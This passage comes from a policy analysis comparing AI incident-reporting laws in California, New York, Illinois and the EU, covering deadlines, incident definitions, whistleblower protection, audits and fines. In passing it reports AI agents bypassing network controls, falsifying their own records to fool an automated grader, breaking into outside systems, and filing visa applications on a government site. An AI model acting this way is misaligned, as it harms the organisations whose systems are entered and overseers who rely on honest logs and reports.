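| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | As in New York, in an earlier draft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Yes, in the code |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | External evaluations, but no annual audit of compliance |

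Summaries of these laws give different start dates, partly because New York changed its own. The governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and it was to take effect 90 days later, around 19 March 2026. An amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 moved the date to 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's account.

The Illinois governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Large developers must register with the state from 1 January 2027, but the requirements for a framework and an audit start a year later. The incident-reporting section has no later date of its own, so that duty seems to begin in 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, gives the start of 2027 as the law's date and mentions the audits without giving them a separate date.

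### When the deadline starts

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, but when the period starts may matter as much as its length. In California, the period starts from "discovering" the incident, and the act doesn't define discovery. A developer that spends a month working out what its agents did could argue that it discovered the incident only at the end of that month.

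In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the start at that moment or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Counting from the later of the two would leave the words about reasonable belief with almost no effect, though a company might claim that reading. The reasonable-belief standard is close to the EPA's.

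Suppose all these rules had been in force and the Hugging Face breach had met the threshold in each. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

| Rules | Start of the period | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | Reasonable belief, 20 July | 23 July |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness, 20 July | 25 July |
| California | Discovery, 20 July at the earliest | 4 August or later |

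OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have made it disclose sooner. They would have mattered more after the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found in August and reported to the Australian government on 10 September. A 72-hour limit would have expired by 3 September at the latest. California's limit could have run until 15 September if OpenAI found the breach on 31 August.

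However, those reports would have gone to offices in Albany, Springfield and Sacramento, and none of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York that warning doesn't replace the 72-hour report, as Infobae notes.

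Under all three laws, an incident report must include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The laws don't require the developer to report when it found out about the incident, although the deadline depends on that date. New York's new enforcement office can add requirements by regulation, and the date of discovery would be an obvious first addition.

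### Why the Hugging Face breach counted in Brussels but not in Sacramento

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception inside a test designed to provoke it does not count.

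Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face breach, and nothing suggests it caused close to a billion dollars in damage, so the first three definitions don't cover it.

The fourth is harder to dismiss. Agents bypassed OpenAI's network controls and falsified some of their own records during a test that was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. SB 53 also lists unsupervised cyberattacks under catastrophic risk. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated grader, and it is debatable whether small falsified entries demonstrate a higher risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes. The officials' conclusion was reasonable, though a broader reading was possible once investigators found the falsified records in August.

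Some incidents count under the EU code because of their type. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists deaths, severe harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and major cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. A breach at another company can therefore qualify even if nobody is injured. OpenAI's notice doesn't prove that the breach met this definition, because a cautious company may report a doubtful case.

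New York and Illinois use California's four definitions almost word for word, so the breach would probably have fallen below their thresholds too, in which case the 72-hour reporting deadline would not have applied.

### Who else may see or say something

Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. California's emergency office will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Confidentiality makes reporting less damaging for a developer, since customers and competitors won't read the report, and the disclosure models predict that developers will report more as a result. But a developer could fully obey the law without giving the public anything to assess.

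Employees can supply some of what a report omits. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also bars developers from using contracts to prevent these reports. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

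This protects only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. An engineer who told a journalist about the German wiki would get no protection from this part of SB 53, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to reports within its scope. The section also doesn't prohibit a contract like OpenAI's old exit agreement that stops former staff from criticising a system card in public, so readers still can't infer much from their silence.

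The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Illinois does protect AI employees. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, notes that SB 315 also extends the state's general ban on retaliation to people who report violations in good faith. In Europe, the protection comes from the code, which requires signatories to protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

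Only Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. Auditors may see unredacted documents, and the developer has to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

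The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks and transparency reports, not the section on incident reporting. An auditor could examine a developer's procedures for identifying incidents, because the framework must describe them, but would not necessarily check whether the developer had reported every incident it found, which was the more important question for 2026.

### What Washington and Canberra have done

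*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Other laws cover parts of the problem. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state has a law on notifying people when a breach exposes their personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

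In October, after Anthropic reported that its model had filed visa applications on a live government website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. No federal statute appears to back this demand. The task force had not yet told companies how to report, and a few days later it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process.

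The guidance that three federal agencies published the next day is voluntary. According to Hoefer, the guidance covers near misses as well as control incidents and asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before they restart a system. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly count as a control incident, because the definition doesn't require injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The definition does exclude attacks in which an outsider tricked the model.

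California could make some federal guidance binding. SB 53 lets the emergency office accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's own incident rules, if the document's reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that opted in would break California law if it failed to meet the federal standards. It is unclear whether the October guidance is strict enough. Illinois would also want any federal substitute to require independent audits.

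Congress has so far produced only proposals. One bill would make companies report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another proposal would create a duty of care and let the commerce secretary ask developers for evidence that they are taking precautions. Australia's government has made a political commitment by accepting 18 recommendations from a review, but developers there will have no new legal duties until legislation or regulation creates them.

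Official inquiries can cover incidents that fall below every reporting threshold, as the Australian parliament's did with the Medicare breach. But whether a developer must answer depends on the inquiry's powers. OpenAI refused to answer the letter from two members of the US Congress, according to one of them, and there is no penalty for refusing to answer such a letter.

### How much a compelled document should count

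Legal disclosure duties make developers easier to compare. In 2025 Google could treat a widely available model as a preview, and OpenAI could decline to write a system card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. SB 53 leaves less room for either argument against disclosing. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. The duty to disclose applies to any new model above the computing threshold, even if a better model exists.

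The law also gives readers some reason to believe developers' statements, because it bans materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A misleading account of who discovered a breach, like the one in OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, probably falls outside the ban because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk.

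The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. If the attorney general detects one in five unreported incidents, the expected fine for staying silent is at most $200,000. That may be enough to make a company file a confidential form, but hardly enough to make it publish something that could lose it a large contract.

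The threat of a fine gives lawyers reason to make each sentence of a disclosure accurate and to leave out anything the law doesn't require. The published summaries can be short, and developers may redact trade secrets and security details. However, they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows and keep the original for five years, duties that don't apply to a voluntary system card.

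Compliance is weak evidence of candour because nearly every developer has a reason to comply. In an invented example, candid developers file a required report on time in 98% of cases and secretive ones in 90%, and a reader initially thinks the two types equally likely. An on-time report raises the chance that a developer is candid only from 50% to 52%, while a late or missing report lowers it to about 17%. The best evidence of candour is therefore what a developer discloses beyond the required minimum. For example, Anthropic admitted in 2025 that it had left a dataset out of a model's training, although no state law required the admission.

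### The arguments over mandates

California's legislature justified SB 53 by saying that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Most companies scored in both the 2025 Transparency Index and the earlier one had lost points, which gives the legislature's claim some support.

The approach comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts prepared for the governor. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, summarises it. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, which government can then check. A disclosure law also lets governments collect evidence before choosing stricter rules, since acting too early may entrench bad rules and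 waiting to act may leave people exposed.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that competition could otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Its support is partly self-interested, because a company that already publishes a lot gains when its competitors have to do the same. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the theory of disclosure costs supports it, since a developer that publishes when its competitors don't is at a disadvantage.

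In *AI Model Facts*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues the opposing case, that transparency mandates bring users little benefit and burden startups most. A large company can assign lawyers and policy staff to a disclosure, while a startup may not even have a general counsel. If every state wrote its own rules, a small team might have to follow 50 different sets, which would leave the market more concentrated.

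This is a good argument against broad mandates but a weaker one against these three laws. Their most expensive duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. A startup that adapts somebody else's model doesn't become a frontier developer unless it uses the threshold amount of computing power itself. For smaller frontier developers, the required transparency report resembles the fact sheet Perault proposes as an alternative, which would include a model's release date and languages. They would still have to watch for critical incidents, which costs money. The worry about a patchwork is also fair, since the three laws share definitions but have different deadlines, agencies and fees.

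Perault's other objection is constitutional. US courts generally accept compelled commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court struck down a California requirement that companies assess the risk of children seeing harmful material online. It held that the First Amendment limits even disclosures that only the government sees. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a law that made social media companies report on their content moderation. Perault thinks making developers speculate about future safety risks is similar to these requirements, because it forces them to express an opinion on a disputed subject.

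The objection is strong against the risk assessments, because reasonable experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The state's best reply is probably that SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds and summarise its own assessments, so the opinion is at least the company's own. Incident reports are much safer from the objection, because the date and description of an event are facts. Under SB 53, if a court strikes down one provision, the others survive, so California could lose the risk summaries and keep the incident reports.

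### Release day or a regular schedule

All three state laws tie their main public report to a model's release. This timing helps customers, who need the information when they choose a product, and it would have prevented the missing reports of spring 2025. Developers rush their releases, however, and the pressure to avoid delays may lead safety staff to produce a worse report.

A model can also do harm before it is released, or without ever being released. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a report due on release day would never have covered it. If developers start keeping their most capable models for internal use, release reports will describe the less dangerous ones. Heavy reporting requirements at release could encourage developers to do this.

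A law could instead require public reports every quarter, or within about a month of a release, covering even unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale. Developers could delay publishing the most sensitive details by a few months. This approach uses tests of an earlier model as evidence about its successor, so it works only if progress is gradual and precautions have some margin for error. If models began to improve much faster, a quarterly report could be out of date by the time it was published.

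California already has part of this system in its quarterly summaries of internal risk, but only the emergency office sees them. A sensible combination would keep a short release-day report that includes the results behind the decision to release, and add a public version of the quarterly summary.

### The first year of SB 53 and proposals for change

In its assessment of SB 53 after a year, the Carnegie report calls the law a critical first step. It warns that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape the system for years. California also needs to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach, which nobody had to report to the state, suggests that hearing about incidents is the most urgent concern.

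Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One now works for the emergency office that receives reports under the law, another for Anthropic, and an adviser for OpenAI. This is only a mild reason for caution, because they finished their work on the report before moving and the three employers don't all have the same interests.

There is little evidence yet that requiring developers to justify changes to their frameworks has made them more open. In Zhu's small sample, silent changes did not decrease after the law took effect.

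GovAI makes seven recommendations for incident reporting. The table pairs each with a case from 2026 that it might have affected.

| Recommendation | A case it might have affected |
|---|---|
| Include near misses | Google's three break-ins, which the company considered harmless |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | The break-ins during Irregular's tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | The Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI set the scope |
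| Require more reliable attribution of agents | The attempts on Library and Archives Canada, which nobody has firmly attributed |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | The staff messages that could explain OpenAI's decision on 27 June |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI's wait before telling Australia about the Medicare breach |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and share the lessons | Irregular's faulty test environment, which four developers used |

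The state laws already cover incidents during internal use if they are severe enough, so the first recommendation would change more than the second. That recommendation would also bring in many minor reports, and an office with few technical staff could miss the serious ones. A short form for near misses, with a full report only on request, would reduce that problem.

The EU is closer to the fifth recommendation. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the code makes developers of the most capable models track relevant information before an incident happens, because the early signs are scattered and easily overwritten.

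Safe harbour may be the hardest recommendation to get right. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to other developers. California's exemption from records requests keeps such a report from journalists, but SB 53 does not stop a court from ordering the company to hand it over.

A pilot scheme could borrow the FAA's rule and bar the authorities from using a timely report to punish the company that filed it. The protection would have to cover only the report, not the facts in it, or a developer could shield its most damaging evidence by reporting it. Victims should keep their right to sue, and a company should lose the protection if it reported to the state but did not tell the victim. Even then, developers would file few reports of incidents that they have no duty to report and that outsiders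 are unlikely to discover.
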